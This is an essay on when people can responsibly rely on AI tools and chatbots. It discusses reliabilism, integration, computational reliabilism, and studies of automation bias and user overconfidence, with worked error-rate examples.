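If Amna ignores the silences, 98% of the beliefs she forms with EarSpeak are true. A published accuracy figure for an AI tool therefore doesn't settle how reliable a particular person will be when using it. But a user's skill has limits. If EarSpeak's speech were no more accurate than guessing, no rule for listening to it would give her a reliable way to form beliefs.

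Her rule also makes her miss some true beliefs. In every thousand cases, she would previously have formed 866 true beliefs and 134 false ones. Now she forms 686 true beliefs and 14 false ones, and in the other 300 cases she has to do without EarSpeak. She has given up 180 true beliefs to avoid 120 false ones. This is worthwhile if each false belief means walking into a door, but not if mistakes are harmless and she has no other way to find out what is in front of her.

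The rule protects Amna only from the fault she knows about. Suppose the accuracy of the spoken reports later falls from 98% to 70%. She could follow her rule perfectly and still be wrong in three cases out of ten, and following the rule would not reveal the change. For Naeem and Hauser, responsible use therefore requires Amna both to find a reliable way to use the tool and to be in a position to notice if that way of using it stops being reliable.

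### One chatbot, many subjects

The figures of 86.6% and 98% also raise an old difficulty for any theory that appeals to reliable processes. We can describe the process behind any belief in many ways, some broader than others, and the processes we describe can differ in reliability. When Amna hears that there is a table ahead, she is both using EarSpeak and believing EarSpeak when it speaks. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the right description the *generality problem*. It also affects Greco's careless student, who used a reliable method to solve her maths problem but picked it on a whim, which is an unreliable way to do maths.

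The problem is especially awkward for chatbots, because people ask the same system about everything. If a chatbot answers 99% of everyday questions correctly but only 60% of questions about drug interactions, and one question in twenty is about drug interactions, then about 97% of its answers are correct. Someone who asks it whether two medicines are safe together is using a process that is 97% reliable if we describe it as asking the chatbot, but 60% reliable if we describe it as asking the chatbot about drug interactions, and the lower figure is presumably the one they care about.

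Pritchard says that a cognitive ability is usually specific to a task, such as doing simple arithmetic in one's head, whereas broad traits like conscientiousness guide how people use their abilities. On this view, getting answers from a chatbot takes different abilities for different subjects. Someone may use a chatbot well and notice its mistakes when asking about recipes, but not when asking about tax law.

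Descriptions can also be too narrow. If every question counted as a separate process, each process would be either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable, and calling a belief reliable would only mean that it was true. Naeem and Hauser don't say how narrow a description should be. Since they are interested in what users can respond to, it would make sense to divide processes by differences the user can detect. Amna can hear whether EarSpeak is speaking, so she can treat speech and silence differently. A user who can't tell which drug questions the chatbot handles badly has to treat all drug questions alike.

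This would give careless people an odd advantage, since they could group drug questions with everything else and claim to be 97% reliable. To prevent this, we would have to count the differences that users could reasonably be expected to notice, and most adults can see that a question about mixing medicines differs from one about capital cities. It is harder to say how much people should know about a chatbot's uneven abilities. The theory of integration doesn't answer this, so judgements about responsible use will sometimes depend on how much we expect users to know.

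### Who does the noticing

Palermos and Greco hold that the person would become aware if a process were failing. Clark, who wants tools that extend the mind to work as unobtrusively as memory, thinks even this requirement is too strong. According to Naeem, Clark calls for an account on which checking can be entirely *subpersonal*, meaning that it happens in parts of the mind or brain that the person has no conscious access to. The visual system's processing of wavelengths of light is an example of a subpersonal operation.

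Clark suggests a way the brain could monitor a tool's reliability. In his theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. It also estimates how reliable each source of information is (*precision estimation*) and gives more weight to the more reliable sources. If a tool became unreliable, the brain could rely on it less without the person thinking about it.

Naeem objects that Clark needs such an account only if whatever makes a tool part of the mind must also make its use responsible, and she sees no reason to expect this. Much of our thinking, such as finding the way to the kitchen, doesn't aim at true beliefs. She also argues that precision estimation can't be what distinguishes responsible believers, because it occurs throughout the brain, including at levels that process wavelengths and don't involve beliefs. Finally, in Clark's own example, the user becomes aware that something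 is wrong when the tool breaks down, as Pritchard and Palermos would expect.

Her central objection is that adjustments in part of a brain do not amount to a person taking responsibility. On her own view, the person need not be aware of anything while the process works, as long as they would become aware of evidence against it. Clark could reply that people treat their own senses this way, and that nobody calls them irresponsible for leaving such adjustments to the brain.

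Suppose Saira's EarSpeak is failing, and her brain gradually gives less weight to its reports about tables, so she uses her cane more without knowing why. She avoids most of the false beliefs she might have formed, and by Clark's standard she may be doing well. But she doesn't return the device or warn other wearers, and when a friend asks what is in the room, she doesn't say that her answer may be wrong. If responsible use includes what people owe to others who rely on them, as it does for a doctor or a police force, then Naeem is right that the user has to notice the failure.

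Hidden errors are a problem for both of them. The brain can give less weight to an unreliable source only if something it receives conflicts with its predictions. A plausible falsehood about a subject the user knows little about may cause no conflict, conscious or otherwise.

### Errors that would stay hidden however common they became

Naeem and Hauser concede more to Wheeler than they first appear to when they say that designers should keep an AI tool noticeable if it is prone to enough subtle errors. Their test is whether a user would notice if the process became unreliable, not whether she would notice each mistake. If EarSpeak misses one table in a hundred, Saira has no way to detect a miss before she walks into the table. But if it started to miss one table in three, she would soon notice how often she was walking into them. She can therefore pass the test even though the device occasionally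 makes errors she can't detect beforehand.

The shopper with the iCart is in a worse position. Even if the network mislabels only one snack in a hundred, she fails the test, because the lights would look the same and the snacks would taste the same if it mislabeled one in three. Responsible use therefore depends on whether users would notice if errors became common, which can matter more than how common errors are now. Naeem and Hauser's precaution refers to the number of subtle errors, but their own condition supports a broader one, covering any tool whose failures its users would not detect however frequent they were.

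This may include a large share of the AI tools in general use, though how many is an empirical question. Naeem and Hauser say that chatbots are hard for the public to integrate because nobody is knowledgeable about all the subjects they cover. They then disagree with Wheeler only about tools whose failures users would feel, as Saira does, or know enough to catch. For other tools, they and Wheeler both recommend keeping the tool noticeable, but that would do little to help Faiza with her question about deep-sea creatures.

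It may be too strict to say that Faiza is not relying on the chatbot responsibly, since people trust each other on less evidence. In a case from Palermos's 2011 paper, Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar city, asks the first person she meets for directions, and believes the answer. The stranger knows the area. Palermos says we must either grant that Jenny gains knowledge or deny much of what we think we know. Yet she couldn't have told good directions from bad ones when she heard them, just as Faiza can't judge the chatbot's answer.

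One difference is that Jenny will find out if the stranger was wrong, because she won't arrive. Faiza may never find out about an error, because she may never do anything that depends on how deep-sea creatures get their energy. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, since children learn history from teachers whose mistakes they could not catch and may never discover. We do not usually call these children irresponsible. We expect other people to train the teachers and correct the textbooks.

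Naeem and Hauser accept something similar for altered road signs. They think it unreasonable to expect a driver to notice every subtle change, so they want the law to keep such signs rare. Where altered signs are common, a driver could use the system responsibly and still fail to gain knowledge from it. Palermos also retells a well-known example of this situation from epistemology. Barney sees a barn from his car and correctly believes that it is a barn, without realising that nearly every other barn in the area is a convincing fake. His eyesight is good and he uses it properly, but he was lucky to look at a real barn.

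## What users can learn by reflecting on a tool's reliability

Barney could have protected himself by finding out about the fake barns. A driver who knows about them will stop and walk around a barn before believing it is real. The reflective route is supposed to give a tool's users this kind of knowledge, which they can draw on later without stopping to think. Greco calls this knowledge a *perspective* on the reliability of one's own process.

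Naeem and Hauser use Saira, the engineer, to show that people can gain such a perspective on a tool they no longer notice. When she starts bumping into tables, she examines EarSpeak's code and data and realises that the device, rather than her own senses, is at fault. She could even have EarSpeak describe the screen on which she examines its code and data.

What she learns has to help her later, when she is thinking about something else. Suppose she discovers that EarSpeak misses glass tables in bright sunlight. For a few days she has to remind herself of this whenever she enters a sunny room, but after that she slows down without thinking. If she also knows why the device fails, for instance because reflections interfere with its camera, she can expect trouble with mirrors and glass doors before she walks into one. But like Amna's rule about silences, her habit protects her only from faults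 she knows about.

Most users can't examine a tool as Saira does, but Naeem and Hauser point out that people can learn that a system is reliable without learning why.

### What people can find out from outside

Users can learn about a tool's reliability most easily from an expert. If an engineer who has studied EarSpeak tells her neighbour that it is reliable, he has a reason to believe most of its reports. But he has the same reason to believe each one, so her word can't help him pick out the false ones. He also won't know when her verdict is out of date unless she has told him what it depends on. Naeem and Hauser want companies to disclose their algorithms, training data and training methods, so that outside experts can study the systems and teach the public how they fail.

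A tool's score on a published test depends on the questions in the test. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on chatbot users with 350 multiple-choice questions, chosen so that the model's confidence in its answers would vary widely. The language model GPT-3.5 got 55% of them right, and it would have scored higher on easier questions. A test result is therefore a good guide to the next output only if the user's question resembles the test questions and the company hasn't changed the system since.

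Users' own experience with a tool covers the questions they ask, but they need a lot of it to judge the tool's reliability. A tool that is wrong 26% of the time will still answer ten questions in a row correctly about once in twenty tries, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. To rule out an error rate of 5% with the same confidence, a user would need 59 correct answers in a row. These calculations also assume that the user recognises every error. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and its user catches one error in five, it will seem to be wrong only 2% of the time.

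A tool's early accuracy can be a poor guide to its later reliability. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Since every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much of the drop those suggestions caused.

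Knowing a tool's typical failures is more useful for judging a particular output. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) describes a small, brightly coloured patch that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. When the patch is in a picture, the classifier reports a toaster, whatever else the picture shows. Nobody is entirely sure why this works, but anyone who knows about the patch and sees it in a picture knows to doubt the report. Similarly, someone who knows that chatbots invent references can check the references first. This knowledge doesn't help with undiscovered failures, or with known ones that show no sign the user can recognise.

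### Trusting a system that nobody understands

Together, these sources may give someone good grounds for trusting an opaque system. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this idea in 2018, under the name *computational reliabilism*, for computer simulations whose calculations are too fast and complex for anyone to follow. As Koskinen explains, they argue that scientists may rely on such a simulation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. The evidence can come from verification and validation of the program, tests of how robust its results are, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. These sources must themselves be reliable, so a careless validation study would not justify relying on the simulation.

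According to the theory as defined in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026), a person is justified in accepting a system's output as adequate for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. The paper sorts evidence of reliability into three types. For a system that predicts sepsis, the first type concerns its engineering, such as its accuracy and how it handles unfamiliar data. The second concerns whether its designers have properly translated medical concepts into a form a computer can use. The third concerns public and professional scrutiny, through which people can challenge and correct the system.

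Read literally, the definition doesn't mention what the user knows, so it has the same problem that Hercules and his coin posed for process reliabilism. Ferrario and colleagues partly avoid this by making the evidence central to justification. But a hospital committee may have that evidence while the doctor using the system has never seen it. A good validation record gives her a reason to start relying on the system, but it doesn't ensure that she would notice if the system got worse, which Naeem and Hauser require.

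Koskinen objects that reliability is not enough for science. Scientists constantly use colleagues' results that they lack the expertise to check. She and many other philosophers think this is acceptable only because scientists can trust those colleagues, who are answerable for their work. Trust in this sense differs from relying on an object such as a rope, because only people can betray us. When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they trust the people who do understand it. With many AI systems there are no such people, so nobody can take informed responsibility for how the system reaches its results, and Koskinen thinks validation doesn't solve this problem.

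Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on the scan and cite her training and her record of accurate diagnoses, but nobody can fully explain what happened in her brain. If trust required such an explanation, nobody could trust any scientist. Peters thinks developers can offer reasons like hers. They can use software that highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classification, then hide those parts and see whether the system does worse. Besides reliability, he also wants experts to validate and monitor the system, scientists to help design it, and its explanations to be understandable and reasonably faithful. He admits that current methods may have a long way to go.

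Peters is right that opacity alone can't rule out trust. But Koskinen's point about accountability matters to ordinary users, because they rarely see a system's errors and have to rely on someone else's report of how often it fails. They need to know who made the report and whether that person would face consequences for getting it wrong.

Ferrario and colleagues extend computational reliabilism from AI systems to people working with them. They ask when a patient, say, may accept a diagnosis that a doctor reached with AI. Their answer is that the doctor and the system, working together in a fixed way, must form a reliable process. One sign of this is *complementarity*, which means that the two together make fewer errors than either would alone:

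errors of the team < the smaller of (errors of the human, errors of the AI).

A doctor and an AI achieve complementarity when they make fewer errors together than either makes alone. If the doctor gets 12 cases in 100 wrong and the AI gets 8 wrong, they achieve it by getting 5 wrong together, but not by getting 9 wrong, although that would still improve on the doctor's own result. Ferrario and colleagues treat complementarity as evidence of reliability, but not proof. A doctor who gets 60 cases wrong and an AI that gets 55 wrong would achieve it by getting 50 wrong together, yet they would still be wrong in half of all cases. No team could achieve it with a perfect AI, since there would be no errors left to remove.

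The measure also can't help with the case at hand, because researchers can calculate it only once they know the right answers. A doctor who knew the right answer wouldn't need the AI. Complementarity is uncommon, too. Ferrario and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 studies, in which people working with AI often did better than people alone but on average did not beat the better of the two, people alone or AI alone. In prediction tasks, they did significantly worse than the better one.

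### A tool that is wrong one time in twenty

Suppose a user knows that a tool is wrong in 5% of its outputs but can't tell which ones. It seems more sensible for her to be 95% confident in each output than to treat the chance of error as an undercutting defeater for every belief she forms with the tool. If that chance were enough to undercut those beliefs, it would also undercut beliefs from any other source that is ever wrong, including her own eyesight and every newspaper.

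This doesn't settle whether she should simply believe the output. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, the holder of a ticket can be 99.9% confident that it will lose, yet many philosophers deny that the holder knows this before the draw. If 99.9% confidence were enough for outright belief, the holder could believe the same of every other ticket and conclude that none will win, which the holder knows is false. But people do say they know a football result because they read it in a newspaper, even if the newspaper misprints more than one result in a thousand.

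One explanation is that the newspaper would probably have printed a different score if the match had ended differently, whereas the ticket holder would believe that her ticket was going to lose even if it were about to win. AI outputs can be of either kind. An AI scribe that correctly records the drug a doctor named would probably have recorded a different drug if the doctor had named one. When a chatbot supplies a date only because it sounds plausible, the date may happen to be right, but the chatbot would have given the same date even if it were wrong. A user can't work out from a 5% error rate how many of the other 95% of outputs are lucky guesses.

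Whether a user should check an output depends on the stakes. If 5% of outputs contain an error and a one-minute check always reveals it, checking is worthwhile whenever an error would waste more than 20 minutes of her time, because 5% of 20 minutes is one minute. Small risks also add up. If a letter contains 20 statements and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is only about 36%.

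The situation changes when errors cluster by topic, as with the imaginary chatbot that did badly on drug interactions. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 answers about common subjects, 5 of them wrong, and 100 answers about obscure subjects, 45 of them wrong. The overall error rate is still 5%, but a user who knows about the clusters should be more than 99% confident in an answer about a common subject and only 55% confident in one about an obscure subject. At 55%, what she knows about the chatbot does undercut her belief in the answer, because she has little more reason to accept it than to reject it.

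Clusters matter even to a user who can't tell which subjects are the bad ones. If errors were scattered at random, finding one would tell her nothing about the next answer, which would still have a 5% chance of being wrong. In the example, 45 of the 50 errors are about obscure subjects, so an answer that turns out to be wrong has a 90% chance of being about one of them. If the obscure subjects are all equally bad, and the common ones equally good, the chance that the next answer on the same subject is wrong is

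0.90 × 0.45 + 0.10 × (5 ÷ 900) ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

One known error can be a strong reason to doubt the outputs around it. Anyone who noticed the "Health Hospital" in the London patient's file had good reason to distrust the diabetes diagnosis in the same summary.

### Whether reflection makes people more accurate

In *On Reflection* (2012), the philosopher Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflection deserves the importance epistemologists give it. If a belief is suspect because the process that produced it may be unreliable, reflecting on the belief doesn't remove the doubt, because reflection may be unreliable too. Checking it by further reflection raises the same problem again. Kornblith adds that, according to psychologists, people who reflect on their beliefs often find reasons for what they already thought. They may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

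An experiment published in 1977 by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson illustrates how people can be wrong about their own reasons. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why they had chosen it. Someone who asks herself why she trusts a chatbot could make the same kind of mistake. She may think of its good answers when she was really impressed by how well it writes.

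Part of the objection doesn't affect Naeem and Hauser's view, because they don't require reflection for every belief. The best reply to the rest is that people can reflect on a tool without looking inward. The shoppers consulted their own impressions, but Saira looked at the device's code and data. Comparing a tool's outputs with the right answers is an ordinary investigation, and it can show people that their impressions were wrong. The objection still applies to users who have only their impressions, as most people do when they finish a conversation with a chatbot. Researchers have measured how well people judge in this position.

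### What people believe about a chatbot's answers

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each person 40 questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o.

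To measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a person gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. The 122 participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% to 60%. The probabilities the models assigned, which the participants couldn't see, scored 75% to 78%. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

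The other 179 participants saw explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations gave people more to think about and made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which supports Kornblith's worry. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and a confidence level, a difference too small to count as evidence that length affects accuracy.

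The researchers deliberately included many questions that were difficult for the models, which got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who expected the models' usual accuracy would have looked overconfident, but that wouldn't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, though, and these models are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are not necessarily easier for people to spot.

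### What people believe about their own work with AI

People also have to judge how well they do with a tool's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once for each. Participants got 12.98 problems right on average, compared with 9.45 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had no AI, but they thought they had got 16.50 right. The 110 people with the lowest scores averaged 10.8 and guessed 15.3, and even the 22 best, who all got 16 right, guessed nearly 18.

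Their confidence in individual answers was hardly more informative. It averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. They scored 62% on the measure Steyvers and colleagues used. They also failed the test of complementarity, since on average they did not outperform ChatGPT alone, which got 13.65 problems right.

They may have misjudged themselves largely because they overrated ChatGPT. Before starting, they expected it to solve about 16.5 of the 20 problems on its own, and afterwards they thought it would have solved 17.7. These averages are rough, because the answers vary so much that some people must have entered numbers above 20. But the estimates also rose in the two performance groups that show no sign of this problem. The participants had just watched ChatGPT work on 20 problems, and the published procedure includes no feedback on which answers were right.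 That experience seems to have raised their already inflated opinion of ChatGPT.

Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 452 people, this time with their own group without AI and a payment for accurate self-assessment. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* adds that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, so they had few chances to notice contradictions in its answers.

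A larger experiment shows that AI users don't always overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six final test questions they would answer correctly. They did better than they predicted, by an average of 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with AI alone. The differences between the groups could easily have arisen by chance. The two results needn't conflict, because predicting a score on a short test differs from judging 20 finished answers. Another group received feedback meant to make them think about their own thinking, but it didn't make their predictions more accurate.

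### Whether AI literacy helps

Naeem and Hauser recommend teaching people how AI systems work and fail, because this would give them more undercutting defeaters (reasons to doubt that a system's output is reliable). The first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues offers little support for this. Participants who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was weak (0.21), so self-rated understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. It also doesn't show that learning about AI causes overconfidence, since confident people may rate their own knowledge more highly. But participants who rated their understanding more highly were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

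Trained doctors still follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

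Physicians who received correct recommendations scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The lower score is an average over all six patients, including three for whom the advice was sound. If the physicians in that group did as well as the others on those three, they scored about 62% on the three for whom the advice was flawed.

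Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to bad advice after 20 hours of training. The training may have helped, since untrained physicians might have done even worse, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), a related registered trial, has the same limitation. All of its doctors receive at least ten hours of training, and it compares those with and without ChatGPT.

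*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from language models if they have had AI-literacy training. But the training could improve their results by teaching them to ask better questions, without making them less likely to accept a plausible wrong answer. To find out whether it helps with hidden errors, researchers would have to give the same flawed advice to doctors with and without the training.

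## How prior knowledge alerts a user to an error

People who know nothing about how an AI tool works may still catch its errors if they know something about the subject. A West Ham supporter could have spotted the invented match in the police report, because West Ham played in the Europa League that season, not the Europa Conference League. The non-reflective route depends on this kind of knowledge. Users look again at an output because it conflicts with something they already believe.

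Naeem and Hauser illustrate how prior knowledge can expose an error with the example of a cardiologist who has used a surgical AI for many years. One day it suggests cutting an important vein in the heart. She relies on the system so completely that she starts to believe she should cut the vein, but years of training and practice have taught her to handle it with great care. The contradiction makes her suspect a fault, which she traces to the AI. Her knowledge of the heart gives her a rebutting defeater for this suggestion. Once she blames the AI, she also has an undercutting defeater for whatever it suggests next.

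### From a clash to a check

To protect her patient from a wrong suggestion by the AI, the cardiologist has to hold a belief that conflicts with it, notice the conflict, suspect the AI and check before she operates, and she can fail at any of these steps.

Users can notice that a tool has left something out only if they expected it to be included. Naeem and Hauser describe Saira in her kitchen, where she knows there is a table. When EarSpeak doesn't mention it, she may realise that the device is malfunctioning. In a stranger's kitchen, she would learn nothing from the same silence. She must also have learned about the table from another source, because if EarSpeak had always missed it, the device would never have told her about it. People who learn a subject mainly from a chatbot have a similar problem, because the beliefs they would use to catch its errors may include some of those errors.

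People can also know a fact and fail to use it. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. The wrong name was similar enough to the right one that they did not notice the error.

Naeem and Hauser connect this feeling of conflict to the philosopher Joëlle Proust's work on *metacognitive feelings*. These are feelings about how one's own thinking is going, such as the sense that a name is on the tip of one's tongue or that an answer can't be right. Proust holds that they depend largely on how smoothly the thinking runs, so a person can feel that something is wrong before being able to say what it is. But smoothness is an imperfect guide to truth. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that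 were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read.

A person who explains something badly often doesn't understand it, so readers have some reason to be wary of a muddled explanation. Chatbots write clear, confident prose whether or not it is true, and a reader who judges them the same way may take good writing as a sign of truth.

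Making the text harder to read is unlikely to solve the problem. Hyunjin Song and Schwarz found in 2008 that more people noticed the mistake about Moses when the question was in a hard-to-read typeface, but their experiment was small. Other researchers had reported that hard-to-read print also helped people solve tricky maths problems. When Andrew Meyer and colleagues combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, they found no effect.

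A user who notices that an AI's answer conflicts with what they know still has to decide why. Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time on a type of yes-or-no question, the AI is right 98% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The doctor is right and the AI wrong in 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8% of cases, and the AI is right and the doctor wrong in 0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8%. The AI is wrong in only about 16% of their disagreements (1.8 ÷ 11.6). A doctor who knew these figures would have good reason to defer to the AI every time, but would then accept all of its errors.

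The cardiologist keeps her belief about the vein because it is about as secure as any belief she has. If she is right about such things 99.9% of the time, the same calculation implies that the AI is wrong in about 95% of their disagreements. Few of the beliefs people bring to a chatbot are this secure, and as the tools improve, the user will be wrong in a larger share of disagreements.

Users can also trust their own judgment too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The researchers suggested that the doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but didn't test this.

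The last step requires time and a source of information other than the tool. The staff member who noticed problems in the London patient's summary never corrected them. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that some outputs are much easier to check than others. A doctor can check a spot that an AI marks on an image by looking at it, but checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one without help.

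### What Faiza knows about the deep sea

Naeem and Hauser say that Faiza, who asked a GPT system how deep-sea creatures get their energy, may have "ballpark" knowledge of the subject that would help her notice some errors. If she knows, for instance, that the deep sea is completely dark, she would reject the answer that its creatures get their energy directly from the sun. But she would have no reason to reject the equally false answer that they get it by eating certain rocks. Naeem and Hauser compare her to a child who has learned to estimate and can tell when a calculator is far off. A child who knows that 48 × 21 (exactly 1,008) is roughly 1,000 would notice an answer of 10,080 but probably not one of 1,080.

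Rough knowledge can also make people doubt true answers. Much of the food in the deep sea is dead matter that sinks from the sunlit water above, so most of the energy there originally came from the sun. If a chatbot told Faiza this in a short sentence, she might reject it because she knows the deep sea is dark. Other creatures there live off bacteria that get their energy from chemicals around hot vents, which may sound no more believable to her than creatures that eat rocks. To tell which of these answers are true, she would already need to know most of what she was asking.

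Naeem and Hauser recommend that people acquire ballpark knowledge of many subjects, but expect it to lead to epistemic integration only rarely. How much this knowledge helps depends on how many errors it lets a user catch and how often it leads them to suspect a correct answer.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 5% of a tool's outputs are wrong, and that 40% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones feel wrong to the user. These numbers are invented, but they show how the alerts would work. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 would be errors. The user would be suspicious of 20 of them and miss the other 30. The user would also be suspicious, on average, of 47.5 of the 950 correct outputs. The share of alerts that are real is

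20 ÷ (20 + 47.5) ≈ 0.30, or 30%.

An alert therefore raises the chance that an output is wrong from 5% to 30%, which is usually reason enough to check. The absence of an alert is much less informative, because it lowers that chance only to about 3.2% (30 of the 932.5 outputs that seem fine). A user who checked every suspicious output and trusted the rest would accept more than half of the errors.

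Now suppose the developers improve the tool until only 0.5% of its outputs are wrong, while the user's knowledge stays the same. Of 1,000 outputs, five would be errors, and two of those would feel wrong to the user. Almost 50 of the 995 correct outputs would also feel wrong, so only about 4% of alerts would be real. The user would need about 26 checks to find an error, up from three or four with the old tool. If the remaining errors were also subtler, so that only 10% of them felt wrong, finding one would take about 100 checks.

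In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues reported an experiment in which most participants answered alarms about as often as the alarms were genuine, so they ignored most of the alarms from an unreliable system. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people looking for an object in cluttered pictures missed it 7% of the time when it was in half the pictures, but 30% of the time when it was in one picture in a hundred. If people treat their own suspicions the same way, they will act on fewer of them as a tool improves and they gradually learn that their suspicions are usually mistaken.

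Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program that predicts sepsis and alerts clinicians before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers who later examined 38,455 hospital stays found that only 12% of its alerts were correct and that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not tell how badly the program performed overall.

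Ignoring the alerts may be sensible when the tool is very good. In the example, a user who stopped checking the improved tool would accept five errors in 1,000 outputs instead of three, but would save about 50 checks. Five is still far fewer than the 30 errors that a careful user of the old tool accepted. Whether saving the checks is worth two more errors depends on the consequences of those errors.

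The habit of ignoring suspicions becomes dangerous if the tool gets worse again, such as after an update. If the error rate returned to 5%, errors would be ten times as common, but suspicious outputs would rise only from about 52 to about 68 in 1,000, which few people would notice. Someone who checked each suspicious output would find 20 errors instead of two and soon realise that the tool had changed, while someone who had learned to ignore their suspicions would accept all 50 errors. To meet Naeem and Hauser's condition, people need to keep checking at least some of their suspicions even when most checks find nothing.

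### Watching for liars

In a similar philosophical debate about trusting other people, Elizabeth Fricker argued in "Against Gullibility" (1994) that hearers should monitor speakers for signs of insincerity or ignorance instead of simply believing them. The monitoring can be automatic, and hearers need not be able to say which signs they respond to, but they must be disposed to notice any such signs. This is close to Palermos's condition for tools, on which a lack of doubt counts in the tool's favour only if doubts would have arisen had something been wrong.

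Critics reply that people are bad at monitoring. In 2010, Kourken Michaelian used psychological research on lying to argue that monitoring is no more reliable than blind trust. Joseph Shieber also used psychological evidence against Fricker's requirement in 2012. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed the research on lying in 2006 and found that people correctly sorted lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

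The criticism has less force against the cardiologist. People in these experiments usually judge strangers whose claims they cannot check, so they have to go by how the speaker looks and sounds. The cardiologist ignores the AI's manner and compares its suggestion with what she knows about hearts. Michaelian himself pointed to research on how people discover lies outside the laboratory. They mostly rely on evidence other than the speaker's manner, such as what a third person tells them, and they often find out later. Experiments on lying also provide little evidence of how well people recognise honest mistakes, which Fricker wanted hearers to watch for as well. AI errors are usually more like honest mistakes than lies.

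Faiza has no such evidence against the answer about rocks, so she can only judge it by how it sounds. The criticism does apply to users like her, and they may be worse off than someone listening to a person. A speaker who is unsure of the facts may hesitate or change the subject, but a chatbot can be fluent about anything. But some evidence suggests that people are about as easily misled by a person as by an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to a similar extent.

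A critic of monitoring could say that users like Faiza don't need it. Most of what people tell each other is true, so listeners who believe it mostly form true beliefs, even if they would never catch a liar. The same could be said of users who believe a good chatbot. But people who lie risk losing friends and jobs, which helps keep them honest even when their listeners are easily fooled. A chatbot has nothing to lose, although the company that makes it does. The critic's argument also holds only while the chatbot remains good.

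### Tools reserved for experts

If knowledge of a subject protects people from AI errors, experts should be the safest users of AI in their own fields. Naeem and Hauser expect experts to integrate such tools quickly and propose a rule that only experts may use expert systems. They add that training experts is as important as ever, because AI should complement their knowledge and not replace it.

An expert is suspicious of more errors and fewer correct outputs than someone with rough knowledge is. For example, 80% of errors and 1% of correct outputs might feel wrong to an expert, compared with 40% and 5% for the user in the earlier example.

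| User | Share of outputs that are wrong | Share of alerts that are real | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough knowledge | 5% | 30% | 30 |
| Rough knowledge | 0.5% | 4% | 3 |
| Expert | 5% | 81% | 10 |
| Expert | 0.5% | 29% | 1 |

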